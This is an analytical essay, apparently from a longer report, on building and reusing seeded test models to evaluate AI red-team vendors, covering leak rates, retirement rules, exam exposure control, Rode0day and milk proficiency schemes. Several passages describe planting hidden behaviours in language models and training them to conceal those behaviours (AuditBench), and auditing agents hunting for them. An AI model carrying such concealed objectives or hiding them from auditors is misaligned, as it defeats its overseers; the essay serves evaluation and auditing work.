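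The US government's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and fix software flaws, gave all competitors new material at the same time. Wheeler (2024) reports in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)* that every semifinalist received the same five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx, with newly planted flaws. Seven winners received $2 million each, so a team could have profited from knowing the flaws in advance. *ATLANTIS* (2025), by a competing team, describes a version of the contest that also gave credit for real, unplanted flaws if the team supplied an input that triggered them. Under that rule, knowing the planted flaws in advance helps a little less, because other flaws also earn credit.

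After such a round, the organiser can give every vendor a full debrief because it won't reuse the weaknesses. But every vendor has to be free in the same few weeks, and a buyer who needs a vendor in March can't wait for a round in September. A vendor that finishes early can also tell a slower one what it found.

### How fast a bank wears out

Suppose a bank holds N weaknesses and each test uses m of them, drawn at random. A given weakness stays out of one test with probability 1 − m/N, so the chance that it has appeared in at least one of t earlier tests is:

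1 − (1 − m/N)^t

A vendor with full details of all t tests can expect to already know this same share of the next test. For a bank of 40 weaknesses and tests of 10, the table also shows this vendor's expected score if its real find rate is 40%.

| Earlier tests (t) | Chance that a given weakness has appeared | Expected score of the informed vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 55% |
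| 2 | 44% | 66% |
| 4 | 68% | 81% |
| 8 | 90% | 94% |

The number of earlier tests, t, depends on how much vendors share with each other. If they share nothing, t counts only the tests this vendor has taken, and at one test a year the figure takes eight years to reach 90%. If they share everything, t counts every vendor's tests, and testing eight vendors once each brings the figure to 90% within a year.

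Real vendors are probably somewhere in between. If w is the chance that a weakness used in an earlier test reaches the next vendor, the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − w × m/N)^t

With w at 20%, a vendor tested after eight others knows 34% of its test on average. People tend to pass on several weaknesses from a test at once, so one vendor may know most of its test and another none of it.

An organiser can make test models last longer by testing vendors together. If eight vendors attack the same ten weaknesses in one round, t rises by one, rather than by eight as it would with a separate draw for each vendor.

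### When to retire a weakness

An organiser can derive a retirement rule from the largest error it will accept. Prior knowledge of a share f of the weaknesses adds f × (1 − s) to the score of a vendor with find rate s. If the organiser will accept at most 10 extra points for a vendor with a find rate of 50%, f must not exceed 20%. Calling this limit L and solving the first formula for t gives the number of earlier tests it can allow:

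t ≤ ln(1 − L) / ln(1 − m/N)

If each test uses ten weaknesses and at most 20% of the bank may have been exposed by earlier tests, a bank of 40 allows no earlier tests, because a single test exposes a quarter of it. A bank of 100 allows two earlier tests, and a bank of 200 allows four. After that, the organiser should retire the used weaknesses and refill the bank.

This rule assumes that everything leaks. An organiser that keeps records can do better by counting how many tests each weakness has appeared in. If each use has a chance w of reaching the next vendor, then after k uses the chance that the vendor knows the weakness is:

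1 − (1 − w)^k

If a weakness has a 10% chance of leaking each time it is used, the chance that it has leaked is 19% after two uses and 27% after three. A limit of 20% therefore allows a third use but not a fourth. An organiser that runs 12 tests a year, with ten weaknesses in each, would then need 40 new weaknesses a year, or about 3.3 per test, compared with 120 a year if it used each weakness only once.

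Nobody has measured w for red-team vendors, so the organiser has to guess it. Some cases need a stricter rule whatever the guess. A vendor shouldn't face the same weakness twice. The organiser should retire a weakness at once if somebody publishes it or if a vendor reports it with details that came from another test. It should also retire closely related weaknesses together, because five versions of the same spreadsheet trick are closer to one weakness than five.

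### Comparing vendors that took different tests

With random draws, some vendors get easier tests than others. Suppose half of the 40 weaknesses are easy, with a find rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a find rate of 20%. A vendor that draws seven easy and three hard weaknesses has an expected score of 62%, while an equally good vendor that draws three easy and seven hard has an expected score of 38%. About one vendor in seven will draw at least seven easy weaknesses, and as many will draw at least seven hard ones.

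The organiser can prevent this by drawing five from each half, if it knows which weaknesses are hard. It can only estimate the difficulty of a new weakness.

Exam bodies solve a similar problem with common items, which are questions that appear in more than one version of an exam. Suppose two rounds, with different vendors, share five weaknesses, and both groups of vendors find 50% of them. On the unshared weaknesses, round 1 vendors find 60% and round 2 vendors find 45%. Since the groups did equally well on the shared weaknesses, the organiser can attribute the 15-point gap to harder material in round 2 and add 15 points to the round 2 results on unshared weaknesses.

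The shared weaknesses appear at least twice, so they are more exposed than the rest, and leaking them does more damage. Suppose the vendors in round 2 had heard about them and found 70%. The organiser would think this group was 20 points stronger and the other weaknesses in round 2 were therefore 35 points harder, so it would add 35 points instead of the correct 15. Every vendor in round 2 would benefit, even one that had heard nothing, and every vendor in round 1 would look worse by comparison.

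To limit this exposure, the organiser can share one set of five weaknesses between rounds 1 and 2 and a different set between rounds 2 and 3. No weakness then appears more than twice, but errors accumulate across rounds. With six vendors in each round, a comparison based on five shared weaknesses has a margin of error of about 25 points either way from chance alone. Over a chain of four such comparisons, the margin grows to about 50 points. A small scheme can compare vendors within a round, but it provides very little evidence about whether this year's winner is better than last year's.

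### How exams limit exposure

An organiser may also be tempted to use certain weaknesses in every test, because those that good vendors find and poor ones miss are more informative than those everybody finds. If the organiser uses all weaknesses equally often, two separately tested vendors share 2.5 of their ten weaknesses on average. If the organiser includes the same five in every test and draws the rest at random, they share an average of 5.7.

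Exam bodies met this problem when they began to use adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* (1993) explains that they usually controlled exposure in paper exams by limiting how often they reused a version and how often a candidate could retake it. An adaptive test draws on a large, expensive pool of questions, often all year round, and without exposure controls it keeps choosing the best ones. *What is the Sympson-Hetter Item Exposure Control?* calls this a "greedy algorithm".

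One early remedy, known as "4-3-2-1", chooses among the four best questions at each step, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from best to fourth best. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* says this doesn't protect the most popular questions enough. One reason is that a question passed over at one step gets another 40% chance if it still ranks first at the next. If it ranks first for three steps, the chance that it appears is 78%.

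The Sympson-Hetter method, from 1985, separates choosing a question from using it:

1. The exam body sets a ceiling, r, on the share of tests in which any question may appear.
2. It simulates a large number of tests and records how often the computer chooses each question.
3. If the computer chooses a question in a share P of the tests, and P is above r, the question gets a probability of use of K = r / P. All other questions get K = 1.
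4. Passing over popular questions makes others more popular, so the exam body repeats the simulation and adjusts K until the questions stay at or near the ceiling.
5. In the real test, the computer uses a chosen question with probability K. Otherwise it sets the question aside and chooses another.

For example, if the computer would choose a question in 80% of tests and the ceiling is 20%, the question gets K = 0.25. Later methods avoid some of the preparation. One makes questions randomly ineligible and updates the probabilities automatically to keep exposure under the ceiling. Van der Linden and Choi set out to improve this method in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*. *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* covers another that needs no simulation beforehand. *Controlling item exposure and test overlap in computerized adaptive testing*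 extends Sympson-Hetter to limit how many questions two candidates have in common, which matters if one talks to the other.

An organiser that runs 12 vendor tests a year doesn't need any of these algorithms, because it can plan the year's draws in a spreadsheet. It does need a ceiling on how often each weakness is used, and a retirement rule, because the ceiling limits only the rate of use. With a ceiling of 25% of tests, a favourite weakness can still appear three times a year, or 12 times in four years.

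Exam bodies also watch for questions that become easier over time compared with the rest, which may mean that the answers are circulating. This works well with thousands of candidates but is less reliable with few vendors. Suppose 3 of the first 10 vendors find a certain weakness, and then 8 of the next 10 do. If nothing had changed, a rise at least this large would occur about 3.5% of the time, so an organiser that watches 40 weaknesses should expect about one such false alarm. Even a real rise may only mean that somebody has published a general attack that works on many systems. By the time the evidence is clear, a leaked weakness will have distorted many scores. Organisers should therefore retire each weakness after a set number of uses, or sooner if the share of vendors finding it rises suddenly.

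### Rode0day and other tests that change their material

The bug-finding competition Rode0day went furthest in putting regular rotation into practice. Tim Leek of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who worked on the LAVA bug-planting system, described the aim behind it in *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016). Toolmakers would get fresh programs with unknown planted bugs whenever they wanted, submit their results and receive an automatic grade.

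The Rode0day competition started in May 2018 and issued newly planted bugs every month. *Rode0day* (Fasano, 2019) reports that in the competition's first year the organisers planted thousands of bugs in more than 50 programs and evaluated 35 bug-finders. Toolmakers could take part with little effort. Fasano also published *simple-crs*, a small entrant that downloads the competition's files, runs a fuzzer on them and submits any input that triggers a bug.

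The bugs changed every month, but much of the software stayed the same. Bundt and colleagues count 55 challenges in the competition's archive, built from only 12 programs, so Fasano's "programs" must include several versions of the same software. Versions of jq, a tool for processing data files, appeared in January, March, July and September 2019. A toolmaker who worked out in January how jq reads its input could use that knowledge three more times. The organisers also released the source code of challenges that they had first issued only in compiled form, which was good for research but gave toolmakers plenty of practice material from the same planting method. In the fuzzer experiments on these programs, one simple trick worked on new bugs as well as old ones.

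Rode0day seems to have stopped, though there is no public explanation of when or why. The latest challenge that Bundt and colleagues selected dates from October 2019. Lack of a tool for planting bugs is probably not the reason, because Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues still offer LAVA as a ready-built package.

Organisers can also make new material by bringing back real bugs. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) describes a partly automated system that looks for probable bug fixes in a program and undoes them. These bugs are more realistic than LAVA's. But if the software is public, the fix is usually in its history, where a vendor's agent with web access could find it. An organiser that restores old flaws in a client's chatbot would avoid this problem if the client had never published them.

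The same paper argues against a fixed test set and instead gives researchers guidelines for building their own, partly to prevent overfitting. This is an extreme form of rotation. A toolmaker can't tune a tool to a test that doesn't exist yet, but researchers who build different tests can't directly compare their results. Researchers who build tests for their own tools can also unintentionally favor those tools.

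Among tests of AI systems, CTFusion, mentioned earlier for the gap between old and live hacking challenges, comes close to regular replacement by entering AI agents in live competitions, where other people write the new challenges. However, results from different competitions are hard to compare because the competitions vary in difficulty. An organiser of vendor tests can't borrow this approach, since no one holds regular public competitions on AI models with secretly planted weaknesses.

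### Retesting automated vendors

Some vendors rely mainly on AI agents, whose memory can be cleared between runs. This lets an agent repeat an auditing game that a human auditor can play only once. For Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers gave an agent the hidden-objective game by Marks and colleagues and started every run from the same state. Under realistic conditions, a single agent succeeded in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and having another process combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Human teams could not have repeated the game often enough to measure that difference.

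An organiser can likewise run a vendor's agent on an old test model, provided that the agent has not changed at all since before the vendor learned what the model contained. This applies to the agent's instructions, attack library, saved notes and search tools as well as its weights, because any of these can contain or retrieve answers. After a debrief, for example, an employee might add a line to the instructions telling the agent to check whether the system favours one company's staff. Even with the same weights and no memory of the earlier test, the agent would then look for the planted weakness in its first few minutes.

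To rule this out, the vendor can hand over a complete copy of the agent before its first test, and the organiser can use that copy for every repeat. Many agents depend on a language model hosted by another company, which may update or withdraw it. In that case, the organiser can record the model's version but can't preserve the model.

The makers of auditing agents have also faced this kind of carry-over. Anthropic acknowledges that it used the Marks game to both develop and test its investigator, and that the results may be unrepresentative despite its precautions. When Sheshadri and colleagues built the tools for AuditBench, they set aside 12 of the 56 models, covering six of the 14 behaviours, for trying out designs. But the same six behaviours appear in 12 of the other 44 models, planted by the same methods and with stronger concealment. Only the remaining 32 models have behaviours that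 the researchers didn't use to develop the tools. A vendor is in a similar position if it tunes an agent on last year's weaknesses and is then tested on new versions of them.

An updated agent may contain answers from earlier tests, either in its new language model or in its attack library. Anthropic published the prompts behind its agents and sample transcripts of their investigations, which later models could learn from. If the new model's training data ends before the organiser first used a weakness, the model can't have learned about that use in training, though the rest of the agent still needs checking.

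The vendor's own earlier version makes a very good control. Suppose the organiser runs both versions on reused and fresh weaknesses, many times each:

| | Reused weaknesses found | Fresh weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 40% |
| Updated version | 75% | 50% |
| Gain | 25 points | 10 points |

The old version had no prior knowledge of either set, so its results suggest that the fresh weaknesses are about 10 points harder. The update gained 10 points on the fresh weaknesses, which must be due to skill if those weaknesses are really new. The further 15 points it gained on the reused weaknesses are probably due to familiarity. The organiser still needs fresh weaknesses to make this comparison, and repeating each run can't make up for having only a few. Sixteen runs on the same ten weaknesses measure precisely how well the agent finds those ten, but not how well it would find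 others.

A preserved agent can also help compare human vendors from different rounds. The organiser could run it on both rounds' test models and use the difference in its results to estimate which round was harder, without showing any person the same weakness twice. The estimate would be rough, because an agent may struggle where a person wouldn't. Anthropic found that its agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation, so a weakness that takes 40 turns of conversation to expose could seem much harder to find than it would be for an experienced tester. Using several agents built on different language models would help if they fail in different ways.

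## What fresh test models cost

Every remedy for leakage requires fresh material, whether to replace retired weaknesses, retest a vendor with a suspicious score, or compare results on old and new weaknesses. An organiser that built a new model for every test would avoid leakage from earlier rounds but pay the full building cost each time.

### The work behind one planted weakness

A usable weakness takes at least seven steps:

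1. *Design.* The organiser chooses a weakness like those in the buyer's systems and writes down what a vendor has to report to get credit for it.
2. *Training data.* It produces examples of the weakness, along with ordinary material that keeps the rest of the model's behaviour normal.
3. *Training.* It trains the model on this material, then trains it further not to admit to the weakness.
4. *Checking that the weakness appears.* It runs the same scenarios on the model and on an unmodified copy.
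5. *Checking that a tester can find it, but not at once.* Someone who doesn't know the answer searches for it with the access that vendors will have.
6. *Looking for side effects.* Training may have made the model worse at following instructions, or given it another weakness that nobody intended.
7. *Calibrating difficulty.* Several testers attempt it, so that the organiser can estimate what share of competent testers would succeed.

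Some weaknesses fail checks and can't be used, which raises the cost of each usable one. If each attempt costs $1,000 and half fail, a usable weakness costs $2,000. AuditBench suggests that a common reason for failure is being too easy to find. Its AI investigator reliably caught four of the 14 behaviours, including flattery, just through ordinary conversation, so those four would do little to distinguish a good vendor from a poor one.

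Engineers can add some weaknesses without training the model. To make a bank's chatbot leak a customer's record, for example, an engineer can put a fake record in its database and loosen the rule that protects it. That might take an afternoon, but the organiser still has to design the weakness and do all the checks.

Calibration is awkward because testers who learn a model's weakness can't be fairly tested on it again. If five of ten testers find a weakness, the 95% confidence interval for the true find rate is 19% to 81%, and all ten may now know what it is. In a trade with 100 suitable testers, a vendor's next team could easily include one of those ten. The organiser can bar them from vendors' teams, but they will want payment for the work they lose. The organiser could instead recruit academics or retired testers, if they find about as much as working testers do. An AI agent can start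 each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, but a weakness that is hard for an agent to find may be easy for a person.

### Computing and labour

AuditBench gives a good idea of how much material and computing the other steps take. Sheshadri and colleagues used these amounts:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training data for each behaviour | 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents |
| Planting | One pass through the data: 750 updates to the model for conversations, 5,000 for documents |
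| Concealment | A further round of training for each model |
| Checking that the behaviour appears | 50 scenarios for each model |
| Checking that the model doesn't confess | 50 prompts for each model |
| Search by an AI investigator | 16 runs for each model and tool setting, up to 25,000 tokens each |

To plant a behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the model's original 70 billion weights fixed. Concealment training produced a second adapter, and they added the two together to make the finished model. One planted behaviour can therefore be the starting point for several forms of concealment. Making 56 models this way takes only 28 planting runs, because each of the 14 behaviours needs planting once with conversations and once with documents.

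The searches took much more work, with 11,648 runs and about 291 million tokens across 13 tool settings, not counting the tools' output. The researchers used quicker checks while developing the tools because a full set of runs for every design decision would have been impractical.

An organiser that only wants to check one weakness needs far fewer tokens. Sixteen runs with one tool setting use 400,000. Even if rereading the conversation and the tools' output multiplied that by 100, to 40 million, the average price would have to reach $100 per million tokens for the check to cost $4,000. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from Anthropic's cheaper line of models. The cost of training depends on the price of renting suitable hardware, so the organiser should get a quote before setting a budget.

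Skilled labour is harder to save on. Suppose a model with 20 weaknesses takes four days of expert work per weakness, and ten testers then spend five days each calibrating it. A budget of $40,000 spread over those 130 days (80 + 50) would pay about $300 a day, which few experienced testers would accept.

Weaknesses planted in the same model can also interfere with each other, as LAVA's different kinds of bug did. A chatbot with 20 weaknesses has 190 pairs that could interfere. AuditBench avoids this problem by planting only one behaviour in each model. An organiser can do the same by building 20 separate models, but vendors then have to split their time across 20 systems, unlike in an ordinary contract.

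### How many times to use a model

If a test model costs B to build and r to run each time, and the organiser uses it u times, the cost of each test is:

B/u + r

The running cost, r, covers hosting, scoring and appeals. Suppose a modest test model costs B = $40,000 to build. The building share is $40,000 per test if the organiser uses the model once and $5,000 if the organiser uses it eight times. By this formula alone, an organiser should keep reusing the same model indefinitely.

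But reuse also makes it more likely that a buyer hires the wrong vendor. Suppose a vendor with inside knowledge wins a contract it should have lost half the time, and each such mistake costs the buyer $100,000 in missed weaknesses and repeated work. A leaked test then costs D = $50,000 on average. The full cost per test becomes:

B/u + r + D × (average chance that the model had already leaked)

That chance grows with each previous use, according to the exposure formula given earlier. The table leaves out r, which doesn't depend on how often the organiser uses the model. All figures are illustrative.

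| Uses (u) | Building share | Total if 2% of uses leak | Total if 10% leak | Total if 30% leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $20,500 | $22,500 | $27,500 |
| 3 | $13,300 | $14,300 | $18,200 | $26,800 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $11,500 | $17,000 | $28,300 |
| 8 | $5,000 | $8,400 | $19,400 | $35,400 |

The cheapest number of uses is three if 30% of uses leak, four if 10% do, and nine if 2% do. An organiser can find this number without a table by retiring the model when the expected loss from a leak on the next test exceeds the average cost of the tests so far, excluding r. At a leak rate of 10%, the first four tests cost an average of $17,000 each. By the fifth, there is a 34% chance that the model has leaked, which makes the expected loss $17,200, so the organiser should stop at four.

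The best number of uses also depends on how much the model costs to build and how much a leaked test costs the buyer. If the model cost $100,000 to build, the best number of uses at a 10% leak rate would double to eight. If a leaked test cost the buyer $500,000, the organiser should use the $40,000 model only once.

Misjudging the leak rate is expensive but not ruinous. An organiser that assumes a rate of 2% when it is really 10% will use the model nine times and add about $3,400 to the cost of each test. Assuming 10% when the rate is really 2% costs about $3,200. Too much reuse mostly hurts buyers, while too little mostly hurts the organiser.

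Testing vendors at the same time avoids much of this trade-off. If eight vendors attack a new model in the same month, each vendor's share of the building cost is $5,000, and none can have learned about the model from an earlier test.

### How much automation saves

AuditBench used language models for much of the work, from writing the training data to scoring how strongly each behaviour appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the software for this, so another organiser could plant a fifteenth behaviour for much less than the first one cost.

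Cheaper models reduce the cost of each test and make it sensible to retire each model sooner. If automation cut B from $40,000 to $10,000 and 10% of uses leaked, the best number of uses would fall from four to two, and the cost per test from $17,000 to $7,500. Single use becomes the best choice once a model costs less to build than the expected loss from leaks on a second use, which is 10% of $50,000, or $5,000, with these figures.

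Cutting the cost to anywhere near $5,000 may be hard. If $15,000 of the original $40,000 goes to human testers for calibration, automating everything else would still leave a cost of $15,000. Human checking is also a bad place to save money, since so many errors in FrontierMath got past it.

The released software has other limits. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote its example conversations with a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which follows requests an ordinary commercial model might refuse. An outside organiser might need an openly available model to write examples of harmful behaviour. The software plants tendencies in a model, so it won't produce other weaknesses, such as a badly protected database or a tool with too many permissions. Weaknesses made by the same automatic process can also share traces that vendors learn to recognise, so some of the savings should be spent on varying the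 method.

### A price list from milk testing

Since no public scheme tests red-team vendors on seeded models, there is no public price for such a test. Laboratory proficiency schemes do publish prices, and theirs are tiny by comparison. US laboratories that test Grade A milk, the kind people drink, have to show every year that their analysts get the right results. Wisconsin DATCP's *2026 Wisconsin Milk Proficiency Testing* (2025), from the state's agriculture department, offers a set of 22 samples for $105, or less than $5 a sample. There is also a fee of $15 to $25 per analyst for each test. A laboratory whose three analysts each do the plate count, coliform and phosphatase tests would pay:

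$105 + (3 × 3 × $25) = $330

Even at $40,000, a seeded model with 20 weaknesses costs $2,000 per weakness.

Milk samples are cheap partly because one batch can supply every laboratory. The 2026 samples were due to arrive on 24 March, and laboratories had until 10 April to report. Leonard Polzin of the University of Wisconsin–Madison's extension service counts more than 100 participating laboratories, so the cost of making the samples is spread over all of them in a single round. A round for red-team vendors might attract only ten participants to share the cost of building the test models.

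The samples also need very little secrecy. Laboratories know they are testing for bacteria and drug residues, and only have to find out which samples contain them and how much. The organiser can therefore make a new test each year by changing the amounts. Each new test model, however, needs a different kind of planted weakness, because much of a vendor's work is finding out what kind to look for.

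The fees may not cover the full cost. Polzin, in *Suspension of FDA's Grade "A" Milk Proficiency Testing Program*, assumes for the sake of argument that the federal government spent $1 million a year on the scheme. Divided among 100 laboratories, that would be $10,000 each, about 30 times the $330 in the example. The real subsidy could be much smaller.

Making the test shorter also saves money. Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *2025 PMO Changes* lists a cut from 14 to 6 in the minimum number of proficiency samples for certain automated methods. This may be reasonable for a machine that measures each sample precisely, but the saving would not be worth it for a vendor test, where each weakness gives only a yes or a no. The 95% confidence interval for a vendor's detection rate is 23% to 77% if it finds 7 of 14 weaknesses, and 12% to 88% if it finds 3 of 6.

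### Who pays, and what they want

Whoever builds the test models saves money by reusing them, while buyers bear most of the harm from a bad choice of vendor. An accreditor that pays $40,000 for a model and charges a fixed fee has a reason to keep using it long after the fourth test. It also earns nothing from vendors that leave because the test is too hard. Buyers could ask for accreditation rules that limit how many times a model can be used, and for a public count of each model's uses.

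Vendor fees could fund a testing scheme, but a vendor that can choose between schemes will tend to prefer the one it expects to pass. By contrast, FDA's *Evaluation of Milk Laboratories* (2025) requires certified milk analysts to take a proficiency test at least once a year for each procedure they are certified to perform. Analysts who miss a test without good cause drop to provisional certification, and they lose certification if they miss the next one. Red-team vendors face no such requirement, so a scheme that depends on their fees needs buyers who insist on the result. A flat fee would also burden a five-person firm more than a 500-person one.

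Buyers have the strongest interest in an accurate score, and a group of banks could share the cost of a model. But a bank that paid nothing could still hire whichever vendor did best, unless the group kept the results private. A member with a long contract might also not want its current vendor to fail. And if every contributor expects to see the planted weaknesses, each one adds people who could leak them.

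Government funding makes it possible to run a test without having to please vendors or buyers. But a government that wants to build a domestic testing industry may be reluctant to publish poor results for domestic firms. The milk rules address some such conflicts of interest by separating roles. For example, a laboratory can't officially test a plant's pasteurised milk for the regulator if the laboratory and plant have the same owner or management. A vendor scheme could similarly stop its funders from choosing the seeded weaknesses or seeing the answer key.

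### When the funding stops

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended its proficiency testing for Grade A milk. A Reuters report, published by KSL as *FDA suspends milk quality tests amid workforce cuts*, quotes an internal email saying that the FDA's proficiency testing laboratory could no longer support the testing or analyse the data. The department that oversees the FDA had just lost 20,000 employees. Its spokesperson said that the laboratory's closure was planned before the cuts and that testing would pause while the work moved to a new laboratory. Both accounts can be true, because staff leaving early can disrupt a planned closure. Days earlier, Reuters' *US FDA suspends food safety quality checks after staff cuts* (2025) had reported that a similar programme for the FDA's food-testing laboratories was suspended.

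IDFA, the dairy industry's trade body, pointed out in *Pause in FDA Proficiency Program Does Not Affect Safety or Quality* (2025) that the suspension didn't reduce the number or types of routine tests on milk. The suspension stopped the check on whether laboratories did those tests properly.

Wisconsin's state laboratory prepared and shipped the samples, and the FDA analysed the results. According to Polzin, laboratories had until 11 April to report, and the suspension took effect on 21 April. The timing was especially wasteful because most of the work was complete when the scheme lost the people who were supposed to score the results. An organiser of vendor tests needs to secure funding to run the tests as well as to build the test models, because a new model is of little use if nobody can score the reports.

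The FDA said it meant to resume the testing, and at the end of April Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Suspends Milk Quality Testing Amid Health and Human Services Cuts* (2025) reported that this would happen once the work had moved to another FDA laboratory. Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Reportedly Reinstating Some Fired Food Safety Scientists, Inspection Support Staff* (2025) relayed press reports that some dismissed scientists, including some in Chicago, would get their jobs back, but didn't say whether any had worked on the milk scheme. It is unclear whether the FDA has resumed its own part of the work. The rules still include the annual requirement, and Wisconsin scheduled a round for spring 2026, paid for at least partly by fees. The scheme had a good chance of surviving because a state laboratory already knew how to make the samples and participants were used to paying for them.

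A seeded-test scheme that lost its funding might not stop as visibly as a milk-testing scheme, which needs fresh samples because milk spoils. The organiser could keep using an old test model for years while the scores slowly rose. The organiser can guard against this by paying for each model one round ahead. A start-up grant would pay for the first model, and vendors' contributions in each round, say $5,000 from each of eight vendors, would go towards building the next round's model. If the funding then ended, the organiser would still have one unused model for a final round.
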